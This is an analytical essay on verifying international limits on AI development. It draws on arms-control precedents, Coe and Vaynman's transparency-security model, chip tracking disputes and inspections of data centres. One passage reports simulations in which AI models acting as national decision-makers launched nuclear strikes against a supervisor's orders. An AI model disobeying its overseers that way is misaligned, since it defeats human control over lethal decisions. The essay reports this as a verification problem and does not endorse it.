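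The draft allows members to sabotage or attack facilities as a last resort if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. A state with an innocent military secret might have to choose between revealing it and refusing at the risk of an attack. To reduce this problem, the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but those sites are also good places to hide a violation.

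### China's objection to the H20

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip gives some idea of how Beijing might react to hardware that reports on its user. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with US rules on exports to China. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to locate exported AI chips and so catch smugglers. The Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in July.

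About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain the chip's "backdoor" risks, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to access or control it. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was worried about remote tracking and shutdown, and also asked for documents. TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

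Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons directly to American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" in exported chips. Beijing had therefore treated a proposal that Congress had not yet passed as a reason to distrust chips already on sale.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The company then had to reassure two governments that wanted opposite things. It argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that chips should not contain controls that could disable them without the user's knowledge and consent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop their proposals for tracking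 and shut-off features.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's supporters, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

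On 30 November 2026, Nvidia required smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, software that checks the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and judges location partly by how long signals take. Location checks are therefore practical when the customer cooperates. They would be much harder to carry out against a government that was trying to cheat and had its own engineers and physical access to the chips.

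Congress may still impose a wider rule. A bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among software, hardware and physical checks, including "periodic on-site audits" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In November the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill. On 3 December a Senate committee chairman approved adding three chip-export bills to the defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but none had become law by then.

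Despite the H20 dispute, China might accept some chips that report their location. The American proposal would have enforced export controls against China without giving it any view of American chips in return. Beijing may also have wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But even under an equal agreement, China would have reason to distrust a device designed by the United States alone, just as Washington would be unlikely to trust a Huawei chip to report whether a Chinese data centre was complying. The two countries would probably have to design the secure processor together, or at least let each other take samples apart.

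### Chemical inspections and the president's veto

The United States and China already let foreigners inspect private industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If one member demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. On paper, this rule is stricter than the draft superintelligence agreement, under which one member could block an inspection.

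The Chemical Weapons Convention protects hosts through managed access, a set of rules that lets them shield unrelated secrets from inspectors. During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present, and limit inspectors to a number of buildings that they pick at random. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

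In the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, Congress let the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the president decides that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention itself gives no such right. The Act also requires the government to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry. For a challenge inspection, this must be a criminal warrant based on probable cause, so a judge has to see evidence of a likely offence. Under the Act, inspectors cannot send samples to a laboratory outside the country.

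There is no public record of a president using the power to refuse, and the exception has not had a serious test because there have been no challenge inspections so far. It still matters because if the United States can refuse an inspection on grounds that it alone judges, other members can claim the same right and refuse the inspections most likely to expose cheating.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 Act as a precedent for making American companies obey an arms agreement. It is a good precedent for that, and it also indicates what Congress might demand in return. An AI version could let the president keep inspectors out of any data centre that served the Pentagon, and could forbid inspectors to take computing records abroad for checking. Beijing would almost certainly want the same exceptions. Each country could then admit inspectors to ordinary commercial sites while keeping them out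 of the sites that worried its rival most.

Managed access would also work less well in a data centre than at a chemical plant. The host of a chemical plant inspection can switch off its computers and still let inspectors test a tank for nerve agent, but in a data centre inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. The host could cover screens and hide customers' names while inspectors counted chips or checked cables. If inspectors needed to know what a model had learned during a training run, however, the host might not be able to protect its secrets without also hiding the evidence.

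### Outside evaluators in American laboratories

American AI companies have begun to voluntarily let outsiders in. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside the company, with agreed limits on what they examine.

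These arrangements weaken the claim that laboratories are too secret for any outsider to enter, but they do much less to ease the fear of espionage. The companies chose the evaluators, can sue them for breach of contract, and can end the arrangement if they stop trusting them. A Chinese government inspector would report to a state that wants the company's methods, and might leave the country before anyone noticed a leak.

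A state inspector would also need more independence than a company would want to give its assessors. OpenAI, for example, can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. If a government could edit or delay an inspector's report of a violation, the report would be of little use to its rival. A neutral international team might ease the problem, as it does at chemical plants, but the US and China would each still have to trust its members not to work secretly for the other side.

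### Why human control is hard to check

Inspectors counting chips at least have physical objects to examine, like the warheads in the missile case described earlier. Fujimoto and Benz point out that such inspections let trained experts measure an object against an agreed standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* likewise says that software gives inspectors nothing to weigh or count.

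Suppose a drone finds a target and sends a picture to an officer, who must approve the strike. A small software change could let the same drone fire without waiting, with no change to its engine, camera or explosive. The air force could make that change the day after an inspector watched the drone wait for approval. Reading the software would help only if the inspector knew that every drone ran the same version and would still run it in a war.

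Records of the officer's approvals would be less useful than they seem. They could show that one officer approved 400 strikes in an eight-hour shift, an average of 72 seconds each, but not whether the officer studied every picture or pressed the same key out of habit. A government could also falsify the records, particularly if no inspector was present during the fighting.

An honest government might struggle to prove that its AI systems obey commands. Help Net Security describes simulations in which researchers gave AI models the role of national decision-makers, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The models were older than those in use now, and a simulation is not a real command system. But researchers still cannot reliably tell from a model's internal numbers what it will do in a crisis, so giving a rival the whole model would not prove that it obeys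 commands.

Fujimoto and Benz's work has led to suggestions that countries track the computing power each uses for military AI. This might reveal a large new programme, but a drone needs no more computing power to fire by itself than to fire with human approval.

Physical checks might work for a few weapons. Engineers could build a launcher whose firing circuit stayed open until two officers turned separate keys. Inspectors could trace the wires, which would give them good evidence that software alone could not fire the launcher. The keys would not stop an AI system from choosing the target or giving the officers a false warning.

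## Why the access that proves compliance can threaten security

An inspector who can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement can usually learn other things too, some of which would help an adversary in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it explains the scarcity of arms control better than distrust does.

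They start from the premise that arms races are wasteful. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save money by agreeing on roughly the outcome that an arms race would produce. Fear that the other side will cheat is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree, but it can't by itself explain why states refuse inspections, since that fear is a reason to ask for them.

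### How the model works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. The two states divide something both want, such as influence over a region, and its total value is 1 in each period.

In every period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. "Conflict" here covers any costly response to B's arming, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms race. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming, which may or may not succeed. A may then detect the attempt.

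If state A has no access to state B, it must rely on its own satellites and spies to check whether B is complying with an agreement. Inspections or declarations give A a better chance of catching violations, but they may also reveal B's weaknesses, which would help A in a conflict.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms whenever it can. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a larger share in return. A monitors B without its help if the deal is closed, and gets access to B if the deal is open.

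An open deal, in which A checks B's compliance, has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B prefers to comply. The security requirement is that the access must not help A so much that A would rather exploit it against B than keep the deal.

If inspections revealed nothing A could use in a conflict, B could give A all the access it wanted without risk. A wouldn't need to trust B, because it would discover any cheating in time to respond, and both would save the cost of the arms race. So distrust alone does not rule out a deal in the model, assuming B can't achieve much before A reacts.

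### The two conditions for an open deal

Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 states that an open deal is possible if and only if both of these inequalities hold:

δ[λ + τ<sub>o</sub>(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> − V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>]

1 + δW<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> − k + δ[λW<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> + (1 − λ)V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for an example.

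| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now | 0.95 |
| 1 ÷ (1 − δ) | Total value of what the states are dividing, over all periods | 20 |
| λ | Chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of arming | 0.05 |
| τ<sub>o</sub> | Chance that A detects an attempt to arm while B is open | To be found |
| W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> | B's value from conflict once it has armed | 18 |
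| W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup>, W<sub>o</sub><sup>B</sup> | Values of conflict to A and B while B is open and has not armed | Depend on τ<sub>o</sub> |
| V<sub>c</sub><sup>A</sup>, V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup> | What A and B get without a deal, with B closed | 10 and 8 |
| V<sub>p</sub><sup>A</sup>, V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup> | What A and B get once A punishes B for cheating: the W<sub>o</sub> values if A prefers conflict while B is open, otherwise the V<sub>c</sub> values | Depend on τ<sub>o</sub> |
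| S | Surplus from a deal: 1 ÷ (1 − δ) − V<sub>p</sub><sup>A</sup> − V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup> | 2 |

The first inequality is about secret cheating. The left side is the surplus that B could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

The second inequality covers breaking the deal openly. Its sum combines what A could get by exploiting its access and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If this sum exceeds the total available, no division of the gains can satisfy both states. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided.

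### A worked example

Suppose a conflict while B is closed is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. With the numbers in the table, A would rather fight at once than watch B arm, so these are also what each side gets without a deal. Conflict destroys 2 of the 20 available, which a deal would save.

For a closed deal, only the first inequality matters, with A's unaided chance of detection, τ<sub>c</sub>, in place of τ<sub>o</sub>. B's expected gain from cheating is

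−0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × (18 − 8) = 0.90

and its expected loss is

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ<sub>c</sub>) × 2 = 0.19 + 1.71τ<sub>c</sub>

The loss is at least as large as the gain if τ<sub>c</sub> is about 0.42 or more. If A's satellites and spies give it only a 0.2 chance of detection, a closed deal fails and A needs access.

Now suppose that access shifts the value of conflict from B to A by 2 for each unit of added detection. Raising detection from 0.2 to 0.7, for example, would move 1 from B to A. The two inequalities become

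0.19 + 1.71τ<sub>o</sub> ≥ 0.90 + 0.19(τ<sub>o</sub> − 0.2)

19 + 1.9(τ<sub>o</sub> − 0.2) ≤ 20

The first requires detection of at least 0.44, and the second allows at most 0.73, so any level in between supports a deal. If access instead shifts the value by 6 per unit, the coefficients on the added detection rise from 0.19 and 1.9 to 0.57 and 5.7, and no level of detection supports a deal.

| Value shifted to A per unit of added detection | Detection needed | Most detection that is safe | Is an open deal possible? |
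|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | No limit | Yes |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.38 | No |

A larger shift requires more detection because access improves A's prospects in a conflict. A will then leave B a smaller share of the gains from peace, so B has less to lose by cheating. With these numbers, a deal becomes impossible once the shift exceeds about 3.8 per unit.

The speed of arming matters even more than exposure. If arming had a 0.2 chance of success per period instead of 0.1, even a closed deal would need a 0.97 chance of detection, and the open deal with a shift of 2 would fail. If the chance of success were above about 0.21, even certain detection would not be enough, because B would gain too much before A could respond. An AI agreement could run into this problem, since the largest training run in the earlier example took only 58 days.

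Only one state in the example can arm. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and monitor, and find that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a deal. An inspection rule for AI would therefore have to be safe for both the Pentagon and the PLA.

### Iraq's palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

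After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though Saddam Hussein planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But Iraq kept obstructing inspections, and Washington concluded that it was hiding weapons.

Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspections mainly to protect himself. His palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons work also ran his bodyguards. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to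 his security.

This is good evidence of Saddam's motive. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the United States invaded in March 2003 even though Iraq had let inspectors into a palace the previous December.

The Iraq case is still a reason not to read too much into a refusal of access. If China kept inspectors out of a data centre, it might be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting an unrelated military secret. Using UN inspectors did not solve this problem in Iraq, because Saddam had reason to think that some of them also worked for Washington.

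### Warships between the wars

In the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them. The British Admiralty thought inspections were "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and checking the size of their guns. The powers therefore reached these agreements without having to trade security for proof of compliance.

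Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Inspections might have worked, as they had in Germany after the First World War, and France insisted on them for any general limit.

Britain refused inspections because inspectors would have seen how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain was as worried about its friends as its enemies, because it had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. American officials feared that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

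One objection to the naval treaties is that a party could leave and then build beyond the limits. Japan gave notice in 1934, was free of the limits by the end of 1936, and began building the *Yamato* the next year. At about 65,000 tons, the ship was nearly twice the size the treaties had allowed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany, which their model does not cover. That is reasonable, but it means the trade-off better explains which limits states sign than how long those limits last.

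Leaving a naval treaty at least took time. Japan's rivals had two years' notice and began building new battleships of their own in 1937. A state that left an agreement limiting AI training could complete a very large training run within months, and might have the chips ready on the day it left.

The *Yamato* also casts some doubt on how well spies could enforce the limits. Spies could count battleships more easily than they could measure them, and Japan hid the ship's size and guns so effectively that American naval intelligence underestimated both for most of the war.

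### Intermediate-range missiles

The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles is Coe and Vaynman's main example of an open deal. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles it banned were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. The United States needed inspections to be sure that the Soviet Union had destroyed them and was not making more.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, saying the Americans would use the inspections to study other Soviet weapons.

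Washington later turned against its own idea of "anywhere, anytime" inspections. The CIA wanted no on-site inspections at all. Officials nicknamed the inspection plan "Fruit Loops" because, in theory, Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a Kellogg's cereal factory. In 1988 General William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that such inspections put American security at unnecessary risk.

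The original offer may never have been entirely serious. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, expecting a refusal that would make Moscow look bad, much as Kissinger had done in the strategic arms talks. By 1987 this had become awkward, because the Americans now wanted inspectors to stay at the gate of a missile factory and the Soviets were offering to let them inside.

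The final treaty let each side monitor the exits of one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The Soviet factory made the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage as the banned SS-20 but a different second stage. Inspectors at the exit had an X-ray machine that could measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. The neutron detectors did a similar job at missile bases. The Soviets later complained that the X-ray images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

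In Coe and Vaynman's view, this trade-off eased enough to allow a deal. But the Soviet leadership had changed along with the technology. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and his political allies suspected that the generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence. In August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreign inspectors visiting Soviet divisions in Europe would "see all that shame", and the civilians outvoted him.

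The two rounds can't show whether the new leader or the new machine mattered more. Gorbachev was willing to give inspectors more access than the machine required, so the machine probably did more to reassure Washington than Moscow.

### Which technologies are hard to limit

The X-ray machine was useful because the two missiles differed in a way that it could measure. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make such checks easy. They focus on two features:

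- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state makes and deploys it, and how quickly it can convert one kind into the other.
- Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology.

Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also built into many other systems, that access teaches them more about those systems.

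| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 and drones since 2006: no agreements |

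Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies moved between categories over time. They judge that 23 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They scored the cases themselves, already knowing which agreements had succeeded, so the tally is weaker evidence than it appears. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons produced an agreement, the 1972 convention, which has no verification.

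The most useful cases for AI are technologies that became easier or harder to control over time. They show that states can cause such changes through decisions that have nothing to do with arms control. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from the same kinds of sites. By 1970 it was putting its missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easier to tell from space rockets. Satellites, however, became harder to tell from weapons. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Washington struggled to prove that the civilian Space Shuttle was not one.

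AI is not among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe tested. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as stealth and electricity, and much of military AI fits that description. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but this is an untested prediction from their theory.

### Where AI falls

Different AI limits fall at different points on these scales. The placements below are judgements, because nobody has yet tried to verify any of the limits.

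| What the agreement limits | How easy violations are to distinguish | Integration | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training runs above a certain size | Moderately easy at large sites | High | Hard, but perhaps possible with restricted access |
| Military training runs only | Very hard | High | Dead zone |
| Software that chooses targets or advises commanders | Very hard | High | Dead zone |
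| Software in nuclear command systems | Very hard | Low | No safe inspection, despite low integration |

A ceiling on all large training runs would spare inspectors the hardest question, whether a run is for a bank or an army, because they would only need to know whether it was too big. They would still have to tell training from other work, but a large run leaves physical evidence. Daley writes that advanced computing "sits uneasily between the cases" of missile silos, which satellites can see, and biotechnology, which is mixed in with ordinary industry. The same cluster of chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

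Detection without access is probably fairly good for the largest data centres and poor for small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that the evidence for detecting sites of about 10,000 H100s comes from a single public analysis. Nobody has established how small a site can be and still be detected, and researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. A deal without access might therefore be possible if the ceiling were very high, but a lower ceiling would require access.

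Some researchers are trying to reduce what that access would reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers only computing that uses thousands of chips for months, and looks for checks that would protect models, data and code even from the verifier. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would lower integration by physically separating the two. But separation helps only if the agreement also covers the military sites, because otherwise a government could move a forbidden run to one of them.

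In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that required military systems to use separate hardware or carry a digital mark. This could make honest military programmes easier to identify. But a cheater would leave off the mark, so inspectors would still need a way to find military systems that looked civilian.

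Nuclear command software does not fit the two scales well. It has few uses outside one mission, so inspecting it would reveal little about the rest of the armed forces, but the software is among the secrets most dangerous for a state to reveal. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman explains that no technique can remove the trade-off when the same information both proves compliance and makes a state vulnerable. To show that a computer could not launch its missiles, a government might have to show its rival how a launch order travels, and therefore how to block one.

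Better sensors can help or hurt agreements. Vaynman expects them to make agreements more likely if they work from outside a country's borders, because states then need less access. Sensors inside a data centre are reassuring only if the host can confirm what they collect, but the monitoring state may not want to explain its best equipment to a rival.

Inspection data can also become more revealing over time. Daley points out that a rival could store harmless-looking records of chip use and analyse them years later with better AI. A host would have to consider what its rival might learn eventually as well as now.

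For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour that a rival can observe instead of the technology. The United States and China could, for example, agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's warships. Each navy would see a violation on its own radar, though perhaps too late to prevent an attack. The pledges on human control cannot be checked this way, because a rival cannot see who or what ordered a strike.

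### Whether domestic opposition is the real obstacle

Earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher and Lewis Dunn, saw domestic politics as the main barrier to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes so much trouble only because the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting security is usually severe. If inspections exposed no secrets, two governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring their most suspicious politicians demanded, and hawks would have no reason to object.

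That explains the earlier inspection example well, where a device that revealed less ended the deadlock between the senators and Beijing without changing anyone's mind about the rival. Coe and Vaynman are right that many domestic disputes over arms control are really about how likely the other side is to cheat and how much cheating would matter.

But some opponents object to the limit itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) state their opposition in their title, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Their publisher belongs to NIPP, an American think tank that argues on its website that China is behind in AI models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it catches up. Leak-proof inspections would not answer that objection. Trump's stated reason for avoiding guardrails, to preserve the American lead, also has nothing to do with inspectors.

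Coe and Vaynman argue that people who want superiority should still prefer to get it for less money. The leader could accept a limit that preserved its lead and save the cost of racing. But the follower would have to accept second place, which China has refused to do with nuclear weapons.

It also assumes that arming is purely a cost, but companies train AI models because they expect to make money from them. If each period of arming earned B 0.2 instead of costing it 0.05, the detection needed for a closed deal in the worked example would rise from 0.42 to 0.56. A ceiling would also deprive both countries of useful products.

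Coe and Vaynman recognise this problem in a footnote on the interwar talks. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and relied on spies to check compliance. But the loss to their economies might have been too great, and Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such losses. A ceiling on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, would be a milder version of the same bargain.

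New START is further evidence that opposition can persist even when the trade-off between verification and security is mild. American and Russian officers had years of experience with each other's inspections by 2010, but Obama still had to promise a costly modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to win votes in the Senate. Vaynman and Volpe take a more moderate position than Coe and Vaynman, suggesting that domestic politics may matter a great deal for technologies that are easy to verify but much less for those in the dead zone.

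The trade-off between verification and security probably explains more of Beijing's resistance to AI limits than Washington's. China's military has traditionally treated secrecy as a defence, whereas the first obstacle in the United States is that the president does not want a limit. The two governments have not yet argued over inspections because neither has publicly proposed a limit to the other. If engineers developed a verification device that both militaries considered safe and Washington still refused a limit, it would be hard to attribute that refusal to the trade-off.

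## How governments decide that verification is good enough

In the earlier worked example, an open deal needed at least a 0.44 chance of detecting each attempt to cheat. That figure came from invented values, and no government has a list of real ones. Engineers can estimate how likely a monitoring system is to miss a violation, but political leaders decide how much of that risk to accept, together with the legislators, generals and officials whose support they need. They can disagree about this even when they accept the same estimates.

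### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could detect tests in the air, under water and in space from a distance. A deep underground test was harder to identify because its only distant sign was a tremor that might be an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

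Seismologists had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up, whereas an earthquake makes it first move down at some stations. But Western experts warned that the country hosting a station could switch a few wires so that an upward movement was recorded as a downward one (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

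Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958, with data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion. In seven weeks they agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The Soviets expected about 20 events a year to remain unidentified, and the Americans expected 100.

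*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States first asked for 20 inspections a year, or one for every five unidentified seismic events. A US document from Eisenhower's time, in an archive published by the human rights group ICAAD, rejected any quota based on a "purely political decision" and called for one based on science. But seismology could provide only the number of unidentified events, with no reason to inspect one in five rather than one in ten.

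By February 1963 better instruments had lowered the American estimate of unidentified events. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 a year and thought intelligence might explain half of them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), by CIA director John McCone. The memorandum also reports that American weapons designers would need six or eight tests to turn a new fusion device into a weapon of limited effectiveness.

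Suppose, then, that 25 suspicious events remain each year and inspectors choose among them at random. Their chance of catching at least one secret test would be:

| | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One event is a test | 12% | 28% |
| Six events are tests | 58% | 90% |
| Six events are tests, but a visit to a test site finds proof only half the time | 32% | 61% |

Inspectors would have a better chance of detection than the table shows if they could pick out the most suspicious events. But no one can tell from the table which quota is enough. A 58 per cent chance of detection may be ample for someone who thinks exposure would be ruinous for Moscow, but anyone worried that six secret tests could upset the balance of power may reject even 90 per cent.

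Kennedy's advisers disagreed on the technical facts. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) describes a White House meeting at which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara judged that six inspections, or eight to ten, would probably be enough to prevent a significant test. When Kennedy asked how large a test could go undetected, the answers included 10 to 20 kilotons and 30 kilotons.

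### Who opposed a compromise

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that anyone could verify a ban on underground tests. They also said in April 1963 that the United States needed to test in every environment to keep its nuclear superiority. The physicist Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a full ban was unworkable because countries could test secretly underground. Conservative Republican senators had earlier demanded ironclad verification, although Eisenhower's secretary of state, Christian Herter, would have accepted an imperfect system that discouraged cheating.

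In Moscow, Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, he believed that Kennedy would accept two to four inspections and got the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. Khrushchev felt betrayed when Kennedy then asked for more.

The confusion involved talks in New York in late 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Kuznetsov later said that Dean had offered three inspections. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied this and said he had asked for eight to ten. He had also argued that two or three inspections would amount to one, because the Americans would never want to be left with none.

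Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, so the two sides may have been only two inspections apart. But they had not agreed on how inspectors would work, and the Americans wanted ten automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil while Moscow offered three. Agreeing on five inspections would not have settled either issue.

In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a nuclear test ban that excluded underground tests, an arrangement he had refused until late that spring. Excluding them removed the need for inspectors because each side could use its own equipment to detect the tests that the treaty did ban. The treaty also dealt with radioactive fallout, the public's main worry, and let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. The Joint Chiefs supported it on conditions that included further testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

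More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Yet Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a full ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 1958 network. Governments did not agree on the text of a full ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later. Weak instruments therefore explain only a small part of the delay.

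China has its own reasons to be wary of the 1963 test ban treaty as a precedent. Kennedy wanted the ban partly to stop or isolate the Chinese nuclear programme, and he told his envoy to sound out Moscow about joint action against it. Beijing saw the treaty as two stronger powers agreeing on rules that put China at a disadvantage.

### Honest objections and wrecking demands

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who later ran the Clinton administration's task force on the 1996 treaty, argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that governments agree on checks when the key players at home and abroad want the limit and think that workable checks would have acceptable drawbacks. She gives two reasons why agreement fails. The superpowers designed verification as a contest, which made cheating and spying more tempting, and opponents of a limit made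 the checks harder to design so that they could block it.

Gallagher had a stake in this argument because of her work for the treaty, but the historical record supports it. The Reagan administration said that a full test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified, so better seismology could not have overcome its objection.

Some objections to a nuclear test ban were both technically sound and useful to its opponents. For example, a state could try to hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. Daley notes that opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide every other sign of the explosion. The physics did not determine which assumption a government should plan for.

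One way to tell whether an objection to verification is honest is to ask what would satisfy the person making it. Foster and McNamara said how many inspections they would accept, whereas someone who demands an ironclad system can always ask for more. An honest critic should also consider the effort and risk that cheating would involve, and accept the same inspections at home.

It also helps to ask whether the critic would want the limit if the checks were perfect. The Joint Chiefs' case for more testing suggests that they would not. McCone is harder to classify because he raised both kinds of objection. He pointed out that the Soviets could avoid American eavesdropping by using land lines, a technical problem that engineers could study. He also complained that the treaty would stop American weapons from improving and leave out France and China, and inspections could not fix either problem.

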